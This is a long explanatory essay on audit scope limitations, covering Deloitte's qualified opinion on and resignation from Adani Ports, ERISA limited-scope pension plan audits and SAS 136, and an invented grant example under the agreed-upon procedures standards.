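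There was also a case for a disclaimer. Deloitte wrote that it could not comment on whether these "or any other transactions" might require adjustments or disclosures about related parties. An auditor who doesn't know how many other transactions are affected will find it hard to say that the problem is confined to specific items. Related-party disclosures can also be fundamental to understanding accounts, especially for a company accused of hiding such dealings. Deloitte's report did not explain why it considered the matter not to be pervasive, and auditors do not have to explain this.

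### Was it a management-imposed limitation?

The standard's two examples of a management-imposed limitation are preventing the auditor from attending a stock count and preventing the auditor from asking third parties to confirm balances. In both, the evidence is available and management blocks access to it. Adani Ports, by contrast, declined to commission a new investigation. It later said Deloitte had confirmed receiving all the information it needed from management.

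Part of the gap was also outside the company's control. Deloitte said it could not comment because there had been no independent examination and the SEBI investigation was unfinished. According to Bloomberg, most of the Adani Group's other companies also received qualified opinions that season, but their auditors cited only the investigation, which is much closer to a circumstance beyond the client's control.

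However, managers accept a duty at the start of an audit to provide any further information the auditor requests for it. Adani Ports could have paid for the examination, and its refusal left Deloitte with the same lack of evidence as if the company had withheld existing records.

I think "management-imposed limitation" should be read narrowly. This was certainly a scope limitation, and management's choice contributed to it, but management did not strictly impose it. The duty to supply information does not obviously include hiring investigators to produce more. If it did, an auditor with any doubt could create a management-imposed limitation by asking for an inquiry that the client was unlikely to accept.

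Calling the limitation management-imposed would have changed little in May 2023. Deloitte had already asked for the examination and been refused, and because it did not consider the problem pervasive, a qualified opinion was correct either way. The label would have mattered if Deloitte had found the problem pervasive, because the duty to withdraw applies only when management imposed the limitation.

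The narrow reading leaves a loophole, because managers who never commission an awkward inquiry have no findings to withhold. Proposals to apply ISA 705 to AI developers have the same problem, since a developer can decline to run a test as easily as it can hide the result.

Deloitte's departure as auditor of the education company Byju's in June 2023 is a simpler case. Deloitte said Byju's had not provided documents needed for the audit, although Deloitte had written to the board several times.

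### Two accounts of the resignation

Deloitte repeated its concerns when Adani Ports reported its results for the June quarter. By then the contractor's balance had risen to 3,870 crore, according to a note by the brokerage Bernstein quoted in India Seatrade News. On 12 August Deloitte resigned with immediate effect.

Deloitte said in its resignation letter, quoted in ThePrint's *Adani Ports auditor Deloitte resigns 2 days before SEBI probe deadline*, that it was leaving because it did not audit "a substantial number" of the other Adani companies. G. K. Pillai, the chairman of the Adani Ports audit committee, replied in Adani Ports' *Intimation under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2023) that the committee did not find this reason convincing or sufficient. He said that Adani Ports could not offer Deloitte work at other listed companies,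 which had their own boards and shareholders, and that the two sides had therefore parted amicably.

Pillai's account makes Deloitte sound like a firm that wanted more business, but Deloitte may also have been worried about hidden connections. Its May report said that it did not audit most of the group, so its work did not cover dealings between the companies it did not audit and the suppliers and customers of Adani Ports. An auditor worried about hidden connections would want to see both sides of such dealings. However, Deloitte also said in May that this limit did not affect its opinion, so it is not obvious why the limit had become a reason to leave by August.

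Others linked the resignation directly to the missing evidence. Business Recorder's *India's Adani Ports says Deloitte auditor resignation arguments not convincing* reported that an unnamed source had told Reuters that Deloitte was leaving amid concerns about transactions the company did not want to examine independently. Hindenburg's founder, Nate Anderson, wrote that Deloitte had resigned after the company failed to provide appropriate audit evidence. Anderson had the order of events right, but Deloitte did not give the missing evidence as its reason for resigning, and his firm had a stake in the story.

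SEBI had designed its resignation form for this sort of dispute. If the client has not provided requested information, the auditor must state whether the cause was a limitation imposed by management or something beyond management's control. The auditor must also state whether the missing information would significantly affect the accounts and whether they tried alternative procedures. An auditor who received every existing document, but wanted an investigation that never took place, could reasonably think these questions did not apply, because they cover only information that was requested and not provided.

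Deloitte resigned 43 days after the end of the June quarter, for which it had already reported. SEBI's 45-day rule would have required it to report on the September quarter as well if it had resigned three days later. The resignation also came two days before SEBI's investigation was due to finish. Either deadline might explain the timing, but it may also be a coincidence.

After resigning, Deloitte was still responsible for the work it had already done. India's audit regulator had warned in June that auditors who resign must still report any fraud they suspect.

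### What investors and regulators did

Adani Ports appointed a new auditor, MSKA & Associates, on the day Deloitte left. The company therefore had no gap between auditors, but the new firm faced the same questions.

Investors had shown little alarm at the qualified opinion in May. Bernstein's analysts thought it could be "a dampener near term". A day after the opinion, Bloomberg reported that all 20 analysts who followed the company rated its shares a buy, though some might not yet have reconsidered.

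In September 2025 SEBI closed its proceedings over Hindenburg's main allegations. It found that the group's dealings with several companies named by Hindenburg were not related-party transactions, and therefore rejected the allegations of disclosure violations and fraud that assumed they were. This does not show that Deloitte was wrong to qualify its opinion, because Deloitte had said only that it could not tell whether the parties were related, which was true in May 2023.

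Some smaller cases continued, and in September 2026 the managing director of Adani Ports, Karan Adani, and its chief financial officer, B. Ravi, each paid 1.365 million rupees to settle proceedings about a company called PMC Projects. Business Standard's *Five Adani group companies settle Sebi proceedings for ₹1.51 crore* (2026) reports that SEBI had investigated bank transactions and security deposits between PMC Projects, Adani Ports and its subsidiaries. This resembles the arrangement that worried Deloitte, but Deloitte's report did not name the contractor, so it may not have been PMC Projects. The settlement ended the case without a ruling on the allegations.

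The settlement in that article's headline concerned other companies in the group. SEBI had alleged, among other things, that two small audit firms signed reports for several of them between 2015 and 2021 without a valid certificate of peer review, a check on a firm's work by other accountants. Later that month, Adani Ports and three other companies settled a separate case about the minimum share of stock the public must hold (Business Today, *Adani Group firms settle SEBI case for Rs 1.48 crore*, 2026).

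### How common such cases are, and how markets react

Resignations are easy to count because companies must announce them. Chatterjee and Mampatta report in *Adani Ports versus Deloitte* that 38 auditors resigned in India in the 2022–23 financial year, and 46 the year before. These figures include auditors who left for reasons unrelated to evidence, and the reasons auditors give are not always informative. Shah Dhandharia & Co, which Hindenburg had criticised as too small for the job, cited "increased professional pre-occupation" when it left Adani Total Gas in May 2023. SEBI had complained about nearly the same phrase four years earlier.

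Counting scope-limited opinions would not show how often managers refuse to provide evidence. Under the international standard, an auditor should withdraw over the most serious refusals, and so may issue no opinion. Among American listed companies, the SEC's position should keep the number of such opinions close to zero, however often managers refuse at first. One event can also lead to several qualified opinions, as the SEBI investigation did across the Adani Group.

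Managers can also remove an auditor. In July 2023 EKI Energy Services removed Walker Chandiok & Co after the firm raised concerns about the company's accounts. A count of resignations does not include such cases.

The effect of an auditor's departure on share prices is hard to isolate. When Deloitte left the Indian housing lender DHFL in August 2019, the shares immediately fell by more than 10%, and the company lost around 40% of its market value over the next two months. But DHFL was already in crisis, so investors had other reasons to sell.

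The Adani Ports case has a similar problem. Its qualified opinion came out together with a quarterly profit about 25% below analysts' forecasts and the large loss on the Myanmar terminal. Hindenburg's report had cut the group's market value by more than $100 billion months earlier, so investors already knew about the allegations behind Deloitte's doubts. A fair test would compare companies with similarly disappointing results, with and without scope qualifications, and would have to separate qualifications caused by management's refusals from those caused by lost records or the late appointment of an auditor.

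## US employee benefit plan audits: a scope limit that management may choose by law

American pension law lets the people who run a retirement plan tell the auditor to leave out most of its assets. In an ordinary audit, a restriction that serious would normally lead the auditor to resign or disclaim an opinion. The Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) found that 83% of plan audits in 2020 had this restriction. For decades, the usual result was a disclaimer with no further consequences.

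The scope limit comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which Congress passed a decade after the carmaker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, and could not fully pay the pensions of some 4,000 employees. Almost every plan with more than 100 participants must file an annual report with the Department of Labor, including an independent accountant's report on its financial statements. The plan's administrator, usually the employer, hires the accountant but must do so on behalf of the participants. The ERISA Advisory Council's *Advisory Council Report on Employee Benefit Plan Auditing and Financial Reporting Models* (2010) mentions a witness for employers who believed instead that the audit was for the employers' benefit.

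### What the certificate covers

The exception is in section 103(a)(3)(C) of ERISA. If a bank, a similar institution such as a trust company, or an insurer holds a plan's investments and certifies the information about them, the administrator may tell the auditor not to audit that information. The exception applies only if a state or federal agency regulates the institution and examines it periodically. The Senate committee that considered the bill said the exception would prevent duplicate audits of institutions the government already examined.

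The certificate must state that the investment information is accurate and complete. Brokers and dealers cannot issue one. The administrator is responsible for checking that the institution qualifies, which can be difficult when a record-keeping firm signs on a bank's behalf. The Department of Labor dealt with such a case in its *Information Letter 05-17-2002* (2002). GRF's *Management Certification Assessment Tool* (2022), an accounting firm's checklist for administrators, warns that other language in the certificate or the accompanying reports may cast doubt on the figures.

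The auditor still has to test participants' records, contributions, benefit payments and the related internal controls, even if the bank has certified some of this information. But the auditor does not test whether the certified investments exist, whether the plan owns them or what they are worth. The council noted that the plan's auditor would probably miss any fraud in those investments.

The exception does not limit how much of a plan can go unaudited. Plans that filed audited statements for 2010 held $5.7 trillion for 93 million participants, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2012). Auditors left out $3.3 trillion of these assets, or 58%, up from about $520 billion, or 43%, in 1989, according to an excerpt in BenefitsLink's *$3 Trillion at Risk Due to Availability of Limited Scope Audits* (2012).

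### What a custodian knows about the value

When Congress wrote the exception, plans mostly owned listed shares and bonds. Banks kept the paper certificates in their vaults, where the banks' own auditors and regulators could count them, and anyone could look up the prices. Plans now also invest in hedge funds, private equity and other assets with no market price.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Limited-Scope Audits Provide Inadequate Protections to Retirement Plan Participants* (2014) examined 44 pension plans with at least a fifth of their money in such assets. In 82% of cases, the custodian (the institution that held and certified the assets) only kept records. It took the values from others, often the investment fund itself, and certified that its own records were accurate and complete. Most administrators then accepted the figures with little or no checking, and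 a fifth of them accepted statements clearly marked "unaudited".

The inspector general chose plans with many hard-to-value assets, so these plans were not typical. A custodian that copies prices poses much less risk to a plan that owns only listed shares. A regulated bank is also a far better source than the fictitious suppliers who vouched for McKesson & Robbins' inventory. But a genuine certificate can still contain a figure that nobody independent has checked.

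Suppose a plan with individual accounts reports assets of $100 million, and its bank certifies $95 million of that. As instructed, the auditor does not audit the certified amount. That amount includes a stake in a private fund, which the fund's manager values at $20 million but which is worth $12 million. The bank has copied the manager's figure correctly. A participant who owns 1% of the plan and leaves will receive $1 million instead of $920,000, and the extra $80,000 will come from the other participants' savings.

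### From a disclaimer to a two-part opinion

Before the change, the auditor of such a plan disclaimed an opinion on the financial statements and gave a narrower opinion that the form and content of the other information complied with the Labor Department's reporting rules. The department's chief accountant asked the AICPA to reconsider this report. The AICPA's draft standard *Forming an Opinion and Reporting on Financial Statements of Employee Benefit Plans* (2017) records the department's concern that the disclaimer might confuse auditors about what they still had to do and so contribute to poor audits.

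The AICPA issued the final standard, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 136 (SAS 136), in July 2019. It took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2021, according to the accounting firm RSM (2022). In paraphrase, the old and new conclusions are:

| Subject | Old report | Report under SAS 136 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The statements as a whole | We give no opinion, because management told us not to audit the certified investments. | No single conclusion. |
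| Information outside the certificate | Its form and content comply with the Labor Department's rules. | In our opinion, it is fairly presented in all material respects. |
| Certified investment information | No opinion. | In our opinion, it agrees with the certificate or derives from it. |

In the third row, auditors only compare the figures in the statements with those in the certificate. This would catch a copying error by the employer, but the auditors still don't value the investments. In the example above, the auditor could truthfully report that the $20 million agrees with the certificate.

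Under the 2017 draft, the auditor would have given one opinion that the statements as a whole were fair, "based on the audit" and on the use of a certificate that the auditor had been told not to audit. A reader could easily have missed that the opinion relied partly on the certificate. The final version is safer because it applies the words "fairly presented" only to information that the auditor has tested.

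SAS 136 also renamed the "limited-scope audit" the "ERISA Section 103(a)(3)(C) audit". According to the law firm Mintz (2021), the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board considered the new name more accurate because the exception is not a scope limitation. An AICPA advisory reproduced by the accounting firm SVA says this is why auditors no longer disclaim an opinion.

There is a reasonable argument for this view, since Congress defined a smaller audit and an administrator who orders it is not obstructing anyone. But the board's own draft had repeatedly called the same arrangement a limit that management imposes on the audit's scope. Changing the name gave the auditor no more evidence about the investments. The board had changed what it asked the auditor to conclude, so that the missing evidence no longer prevented an opinion.

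The new standard requires management to take more explicit responsibility. According to the accounting firm Bonadio, the administrator must formally choose this kind of audit, assess whether the institution qualifies and check that the certificate meets the legal requirements. The auditor's report opens with a section on the scope and nature of the audit, before the opinion.

### The Labor Department's studies of audit quality

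Critics of the old disclaimer thought it weakened auditors' incentive to be careful. The Department of Labor's *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015) argued that auditors who must sign an opinion have a powerful incentive to follow professional standards, because their work has to withstand scrutiny. Auditors who know from the start that they won't give an opinion on the statements may take less care, even with work that the exception doesn't cover.

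That study and its 2023 successor used similar methods. Department reviewers drew random samples of plan audits, grouped by how many such audits the firm performed each year, and compared the auditors' working papers with the AICPA's guide. They counted an audit as having major deficiencies if breaches of auditing standards had damaged its overall quality.

The 2015 study covered 400 plan audits for 2011 and estimated that 39% of all plan audits had major deficiencies. The 2023 study covered 307 audits for 2020, the last year before the new standard became mandatory, and put the figure at 30%. Both estimates give more weight to the firms that do most of the audits. In the second study, firms that audited one or two plans a year had a deficiency rate of 70%, compared with 17% for firms that audited at least 100.

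Two findings in the 2015 study suggested that limited-scope audits were part of the problem. Their share of all plan audits grew from 48% in 2001 to 83% in 2013, while audit quality fell. Almost 60% of the limited-scope audits in the sample had major deficiencies in areas unrelated to investments, such as contributions and benefit payments.

Neither is convincing. The share of limited-scope audits was still 83% in 2020, but by then audit quality had improved. And 234 of all 400 audits in the 2015 sample, or 58.5%, had a major deficiency somewhere, so the limited-scope audits were not obviously worse than the rest. (Both percentages are far above the national estimate of 39% because the sample included many firms that audited few plans.)

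The 2023 study compared the two kinds of audit directly:

| Plan audits per firm per year | Full-scope audits with major deficiencies | Limited-scope audits with major deficiencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 70% of 10 | 70% of 10 |
| 3–5 | 75% of 8 | 50% of 14 |
| 6–24 | 25% of 8 | 52% of 46 |
| 25–99 | 31% of 13 | 39% of 61 |
| 100 or more | 8% of 13 | 19% of 124 |
| All firms in the sample | 38% of 52 | 33% of 255 |

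Overall, limited-scope audits were deficient slightly less often than full-scope audits. Among firms that audited at least six plans a year, limited-scope audits were deficient more often, but that comparison included only 34 full-scope audits, seven of them deficient, so a few different results could have removed the gap.

Full-scope auditors also had more opportunities to fail, because they had to test the investments and limited-scope auditors did not. About a fifth of the full-scope audits had a major deficiency in that area, compared with 2% of the limited-scope audits. This difference makes the limited-scope auditors look better in the totals. The incentive argument is plausible, but these studies don't establish that the disclaimer made auditors less careful.

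The department has said it will study the effect of SAS 136, using the 2020 audits as a baseline. In June 2026, *Improving Oversight* (Hunt 2026) still described the 2023 study as the most recent, so it is too early to say whether auditors who must give the new opinion do better work.

### The dispute over repeal

The inspector general has recommended abolishing the exception since 1984. The Labor Department has made several proposals to Congress, and the head of its benefits agency said in a 2012 speech that the limited-scope audit was "practically useless". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also recommended repeal. GAO's *Employee Benefits* reported that a Labor Department study had found violations of auditing standards in 64 of 279 plan audits, and that nine of the 25 audits that GAO itself reviewed had severe violations. These findings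 are evidence that plan auditing was poor in general, but not that the exception caused harm.

The AICPA, whose members would gain work from repeal, supported it in 2015, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The exception's defenders have interests too. At the Advisory Council's 2010 hearings, they were mainly employers, who want cheaper audits, and the trust companies and insurers that issue the certificates. Eight trade groups wrote to the council that auditing certified information was redundant and would add costs without protecting participants. Bradford Campbell, a former head of the department's benefits agency, similarly called duplicate audits "expensive, impractical and wasteful" in PLANADVISER.

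The council sided with the defenders. It had looked for evidence that limited-scope audits harmed participants and found none that was material, except possibly in rare cases. Plans often pay for audits out of their own assets, so a higher fee could reduce participants' savings. The council did want certificates to warn that the institution might not have independently verified the values, and it wanted plans to include the certificates in their annual filings.

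The lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants who receive slightly too little because an asset was overvalued are unlikely to find out, and under the exception the auditor, one of the people who might have told them, does not audit the asset's value.

An AICPA witness told the council that a full audit would cost most plans only a little more, unless they held hard-to-value assets. Repeal would therefore add little cost or protection for a plan that owns listed shares. It would cost more for a plan with a large private equity portfolio, where an independent check is most useful.

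Duplicated work is also less likely for hard-to-value assets, because a full audit would often be the first independent check of their value. The inspector general's 2014 report found that federal bank regulators do not review a custodian's valuation methods if the custodian has no contractual duty to value the assets. In its sample, regulators could have reviewed those methods at only 18% of the custodians. One state regulator said its examinations were no substitute for an annual audit of the plan.

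A narrower rule could keep the exception for assets with market prices and remove it for the rest. The Labor Department made a related proposal in 2015, suggesting that instead of repealing the exception, Congress could let the department define when a limited-scope audit was an acceptable substitute for a full one. The SEC already rejects limited-scope audits for plans that must file with it, generally those that let employees invest their own contributions in company stock. About 2,000 plans filed in the year before the council's hearings.

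The dispute has continued since SAS 136. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) again called for repeal of the scope limit and still referred to "no opinion" audits. That label is out of date, because auditors now give an opinion on everything outside the certificate. But the inspector general's underlying complaint remains correct, because nobody gives an opinion on whether the certified investments are worth the reported amount.

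### Whether the new report informs readers better

The old disclaimers had mostly stopped working as warnings. The strongest evidence is how willingly administrators accepted them. A pension plan could meet its filing requirement with a disclaimer every year, which an American listed company cannot do.

Disclaimers also became less informative as they became routine. When most plans receive one, a participant can learn little from it except that the administrator chose a common option that the law allows. A plan that had lost its contribution records might also receive a disclaimer, and a participant would have to read the explanation to tell the two cases apart. This effect on readers is an inference, because the Labor Department's studies examined auditors' work and did not test what participants understood.

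The new report should make that difference easier to see. Under the 2017 draft, an auditor who faced any other scope limitation, such as missing evidence about benefit payments, could not use the special report and had to follow the ordinary rules on qualified opinions and disclaimers. If auditors reserve disclaimers for such problems, readers will again have reason to worry when they see one. Participants also get a proper opinion on contributions and benefit payments, which the auditor already had to test.

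The drawback is that approving one part of the statements can make the whole look sound, which is why the AICPA banned piecemeal opinions in 1974. The new report avoids contradicting a disclaimer only because the disclaimer was removed. A participant who sees "in our opinion" next to the investment figures may not realise that the auditor only compared them with a certificate.

On balance, the new report is better for people who read it, because it describes what the auditor did and puts the limits first. It is worse for people who hear only the name of the audit, because they could tell from "limited-scope audit" that something was missing, but would need to know the statute to understand "ERISA Section 103(a)(3)(C) audit."

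## A grant expenditure check: how an agreed-upon procedures engagement works

A retirement plan's auditor may leave out the certified investments but still gives an opinion on the rest. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant gives no opinion and only reports what each check found. The international rules are in the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (ISRS 4400, 2020). An invented example shows how they work.

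Suppose a foundation gives a charity €480,000 to train unemployed people during 2025. Under the grant agreement, the charity may spend the money only on the training programme and must get three written quotes for any purchase above €5,000. It must also send the foundation an accountant's report on its spending. After the year ends, the charity prepares a statement that accounts for the whole grant, listing €270,000 for the salaries of six employees and €210,000 for 160 purchases.

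The charity hires the accountant, so it is the engaging party. It is also the responsible party under the standard, because it spent the grant. The foundation is an intended user, meaning someone the accountant expects to use the report. If the foundation had hired the accountant, it would have had much more control over the checks.

### Accepting the job

The accountant starts by finding out what the engagement is for. Here, the purpose is to help the foundation decide whether the charity spent the grant as agreed. The accountant may then accept the job only if

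- the charity acknowledges that the procedures are appropriate for that purpose;
- the accountant expects to get the information needed to perform them;
- the accountant can describe the procedures and findings objectively, in clear terms that do not mislead and that different readers will not interpret differently; and
- the accountant has no reason to expect a breach of ethical rules, or of any independence requirements that apply.

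The accountant must also refuse the engagement if they know of facts indicating that the procedures do not suit its purpose. The IAASB's examples include unreliable records and procedures selected to bias users' decisions. Suppose the charity proposes to check only purchases from its approved suppliers, but the accountant knows that €30,000 of the grant went to a firm run by the director's brother, which is not an approved supplier. The accountant would have to get the procedures changed or turn the job down, and could suggest an assurance engagement instead. An accountant who did not know about the brother's firm would have no duty to search for such connections.

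The charity's acknowledgement moves responsibility for the choice of procedures away from the accountant. The accountant states in the report that the firm makes no representation about whether the procedures are appropriate.

The foundation has little reason to rely on the charity's endorsement of checks on its own spending. The accountant can therefore compare the procedures with the grant agreement, or ask the charity to show them to the foundation and get the foundation's acknowledgement too. Both steps are optional. In this example, the charity shows the foundation a draft of the procedures, and the foundation asks for a salary check that the charity had not proposed.

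The accountant and the charity then sign an engagement letter that records the purpose, the intended users and each procedure in full. It also records that the accountant will give no opinion or assurance conclusion. If they want to leave small differences out of the report, they put the threshold in the letter, so that nobody can decide afterwards that an embarrassing difference was too small to include.

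### Three procedures and what they found

The main part of the finished report might look like this:

| Procedure | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| 1. From the charity's list of 160 purchases, select the 40 invoices with the largest amounts. Compare the supplier and amount on each with the charity's bank statements from 1 January 2025 to 31 January 2026. | The 40 invoices total €168,000. For 37 of them, the supplier and amount agreed with the bank statements. For three they did not. *Invoice 14, laptops, €6,200:* the charity paid €5,580. Management told us that the supplier gave a 10% discount after sending the invoice. *Invoice 52, catering, €4,500:* the bank statements show no payment. Management told us that it is disputing the bill. *Invoice 97, room hire, €3,800:* the charity paid this amount to an individual and not to the company named on the invoice. Management told us that the individual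 owns the company. |
| 2. For each of the 40 invoices above €5,000, inspect the purchase file and count the written quotes dated before the order. | Nine invoices were above €5,000. For eight, the file contained at least three quotes. For invoice 31, a website costing €7,400, it contained one. Management told us that no other designer was available in time. |
| 3. For each of the six employees, multiply the hours on signed timesheets by the hourly rate in the employment contract. Compare the result with the salary in the statement and report any difference above €100. | For five employees, the difference was €100 or less. For employee 4, the timesheets show 1,800 hours at €23 an hour, or €41,400. The statement includes €46,000, which is €4,600 more. Management told us that it had charged the 2,000 hours in the employee's contract. |

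The IAASB's test of a finding is whether different practitioners performing the same procedure would get equivalent results. Anyone who compares invoice 14 with the bank statement will find the same €620 difference. But the accountant has not checked the explanations, such as whether other website designers were available, and therefore attributes each one to management, as the IAASB does in its sample report.

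The accountant does not add up the exceptions or comment on how serious they are. The accountant may make recommendations but must keep them clearly separate from the report on the procedures.

The foundation might conclude that the charity claimed €620 too much for the laptops, €4,500 for a bill it had not paid and €4,600 for hours that no timesheet supports. That comes to €9,720, about 2% of the grant, and the foundation could ask for it back. It might worry more about the €3,800 for room hire, a smaller sum that may be a sign of fraud. It cannot estimate how many of the other 120 invoices have similar problems, because the 40 largest are not a random sample.

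If the room-hire payment shows signs of fraud, the accountant also has to use professional judgement about how to respond. Depending on the country, the law or the profession's ethical rules may require a report to the authorities, permit one, or prevent one because of the duty of confidentiality.

### Wording that implies too much

The same work could produce a much more flattering report if the accountant were free to choose the words. These sentences use expressions that the IAASB warns against:

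| Wording | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| "We reviewed the charity's purchases and found them reasonable." | A reader may take "reviewed" to mean a limited assurance engagement, and people disagree about what is reasonable. |
| "We verified that the charity spent the grant properly." | "Verified" implies an overall conclusion, which the accountant has not reached. |
| "We tested salary costs." | The reader cannot tell how many salaries the accountant looked at or what the accountant compared them with. |
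| "We found no significant differences." | Without an agreed threshold, the reader does not know what counts as significant. |
| "In our view, the room-hire payment was legitimate." | This is an opinion and not a finding. |

The IAASB does not ban these words, because a word can be clear in one context and misleading in another. Instead, the accountant can accept the engagement only if the procedures and findings can be described clearly and objectively. The board's examples of acceptable verbs include "compare", "trace", "inspect" and "recalculate", which describe actions that someone else could repeat. If a law prescribes a vague procedure, the accountant can ask the client to reword the procedure or can define the unclear term in the report.

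In the United States, the PCAOB's *AT Section 201 Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (AT 201) has a firmer rule that accountants should not give negative assurance, the "nothing has come to our attention" wording of a review. In one of its examples, the accountant checks a sample for shipping documents dated after 31 December. If there are none, the accountant should report that no documents in the sample were dated after 31 December. "Nothing came to my attention as a result of applying that procedure" is unacceptable. A reader would not learn what the accountant had looked for, and might think it was problems in general.

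AT 201 also bars accountants from writing that one number "approximated" another. An accountant who counts the street blocks that a city paved must state the difference between that count and the city's figure.

### What else the report contains

ISRS 4400 requires a title that identifies the document as an agreed-upon procedures report. Besides the procedures and the findings from each, with details of any exceptions, the report must include

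- the subject and purpose of the work, with a warning that the report may not suit any other purpose;
- an explanation that findings are the factual results of the procedures;
- the charity's acknowledgement that the procedures are appropriate, and the accountant's statement that the accountant makes no representation about this;
- a statement that this is not an assurance engagement, so the accountant gives no opinion or assurance conclusion;
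- a statement that additional procedures might have brought other matters to light; and
- a statement about independence requirements.

An accountant who adds a summary must warn that it does not replace the full report. Without that warning, the charity might circulate a summary showing that 37 of 40 invoices matched, and few people would read about the other three.

The accountant also names the ethical and quality standards that apply to the firm. A practitioner from outside the accounting profession can use ISRS 4400, but must identify quality requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants. XRB's *ISRS (NZ) 4400 Agreed-upon Procedures Engagements* (2021), New Zealand's version of the standard, includes later amendments that require the partner in charge to be sufficiently involved throughout the engagement.

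The statement about independence is easy to misread. The international ethics code for accountants requires objectivity in this work but does not require independence. If no law, contract or national rule requires it either, and the accountant has not agreed to it, the accountant writes that there are no independence requirements to comply with. This does not tell the foundation whether the accountant has ties to the charity, such as being married to its treasurer.

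An earlier draft of the standard would have required accountants to disclose whether they were in fact independent, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2020), a staff paper on the revision. The Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB's work, also favoured disclosure. Some commenters objected that the findings would seem less valuable if the report said the accountant was not independent. That is a better argument for disclosure than against it, because readers would want to know anything that made them value the findings less.

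The IAASB dropped the idea for another reason, arguing that without independence requirements for these engagements, there are no criteria for deciding whether an accountant is independent, so a statement either way could confuse readers. But the independence rules for audits could have served as criteria for all accountants doing these engagements. The board itself suggests that an accountant who is the client's regular auditor could agree to follow those rules, since readers may assume that the auditor is independent.

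### When a check cannot be done

Suppose the charity cannot find the timesheets for employee 4. In an audit, this could be a scope limitation, but the accountant here has no opinion to qualify. The accountant and the charity can agree in writing to change the procedure, perhaps by using payroll records, or to drop it for that employee. The changed procedures must meet the same conditions as the original ones. If they no longer suit the purpose, the accountant must not continue.

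The accountant may tell readers which procedure was changed or abandoned, and why. ISRS 4400 suggests this when the change is important to readers, for instance when a law sets out the procedures, but does not require it. The foundation would notice the gap because it saw the draft. If it had not, it could receive a report on five salaries without learning that the timesheets for the sixth were missing.

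This is a serious weakness in the standard, because a client who fears the result of a check can deliberately lose the records, and the accountant may then leave the check out of the report without disclosing the omission.

AT 201 is stricter. It requires the accountant to ask the "specified parties" (the client and the other named users of the report) to agree to a change. If they do not agree, the accountant should describe the restriction in the report or withdraw.

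The PCAOB also has a rule for problems that the accountant discovers by accident. For example, a purchase file might contain an email showing that one of the courses in the charity's statement never took place. None of the three procedures covers this, but under AT 201 the accountant should still include it in the report if it significantly contradicts the charity's statement. ISRS 4400 leaves the response to professional judgement, so the foundation might not hear about the email.

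### What the IAASB changed in 2020

The previous standard was more than 20 years old, and the IAASB wanted to update it to reflect how people were using these engagements. Demand was growing, particularly from funders and regulators who wanted organisations to account for grants, often of public money. The board began the project in 2015, issued a draft in November 2018 that drew 52 responses, and approved the final text in December 2019 by 17 votes to one. The new standard applies to engagements whose terms the parties agreed on or after 1 January 2022.

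The old standard was about financial information, but the new one covers almost anything an accountant can check objectively. The IAASB's examples include airline passenger numbers, the destruction of counterfeit goods and the process for drawing a lottery. So the foundation could also ask the accountant to compare the number of trainees the charity reported with the signatures on its attendance sheets.

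Some of these subjects require an outside expert, such as a chemist to measure toxins in grain. The accountant must be involved enough in the expert's work to take responsibility for the findings. For engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026, the IAASB (2026) also prohibits accountants from using experts who lack the necessary competence or have conflicts of interest too serious to manage.

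**Professional judgement.** The IAASB decided that accountants exercise judgement throughout the engagement, but only to a limited extent while performing the procedures. Some commenters had thought that accountants could exercise none at that stage, since the client has already agreed to the steps. In the example, comparing €5,580 with €6,200 takes no judgement, but the accountant needs it to decide whether a check of the 40 largest invoices suits the foundation's purpose, or what to do about the payment to an individual.

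**Restrictions on use.** Under the old standard, the accountant had to restrict the report to the parties that had agreed to the procedures, because others might misinterpret the results. On a narrow reading, this meant only those who had signed the engagement letter, so a charity could be unable to share the report with the funder that had required it.

The IAASB therefore made the restriction optional. One factor for accountants to consider is whether other readers are especially likely to misunderstand the work. If the accountant does not restrict the report, those readers have only its explanations to guide them. In 2022, the public reaction to a report on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance showed that such misunderstandings do happen.

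Commenters had asked the IAASB to explain how these engagements differ from assurance. The board left a comparison out of the standard because it might confuse practitioners who do not usually perform assurance work. It also removed the draft report's reference to "reasonable or limited assurance", which it thought readers might not understand. Accountants now write only that the work "is not an assurance engagement". This is easier to read, but still of little use to someone who does not know what accountants mean by assurance.

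### Two American standards

The AICPA loosened its own rules at about the same time. Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 19 (SSAE 19) replaced AT-C 215, the AICPA's section on agreed-upon procedures, for reports dated on or after 15 July 2021. The PCAOB still applies AT 201, an AICPA text from 2001 that keeps most of the restrictions SSAE 19 removed.

| | ISRS 4400 (Revised) | AT-C 215 after SSAE 19 | AT 201 |
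| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must accept the procedures | The engaging party | The engaging party | The client and every other specified party |
| What they accept | That the procedures are appropriate for the purpose | That the procedures are appropriate for the purpose | Responsibility for whether the procedures are sufficient for their needs |
| Whether the accountant must be independent | Only if a law, contract or other rule requires it | Yes, of the responsible party, with a narrow legal exception | Yes |
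| Who may use the report | Anyone, unless the accountant restricts it | Anyone, unless the accountant restricts it | Only the specified parties |

The Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) describes a landlord who wants an accountant to check a schedule of maintenance costs for tenants. Under the AICPA's old rules, each tenant who was going to use the report first had to agree that the procedures were sufficient. Now only the landlord has to approve them. EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) suggests that a large company could use such a report to show all its employees its progress on diversity in hiring. This was impractical under the old rules because thousands of employees would have had to agree to the procedures first.

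In return, the AICPA now requires the accountant to include a warning that the procedures may not cover everything of interest to readers, who are responsible for deciding whether the procedures suit their purposes. But a warning is easier to ignore than a request for a signature, because a tenant who had to accept responsibility for the procedures would at least have had a reason to read them.

EY (2018) supported wider use of these reports but told the AICPA that removing so many requirements could have unintended consequences for some users when the work related to contracts and regulations. CAMICO, which insures accountants, calls the old engagement "the gold standard" for managing the risk to accountants. The old rules also protected readers, since only people who had agreed to the procedures were supposed to use the report.

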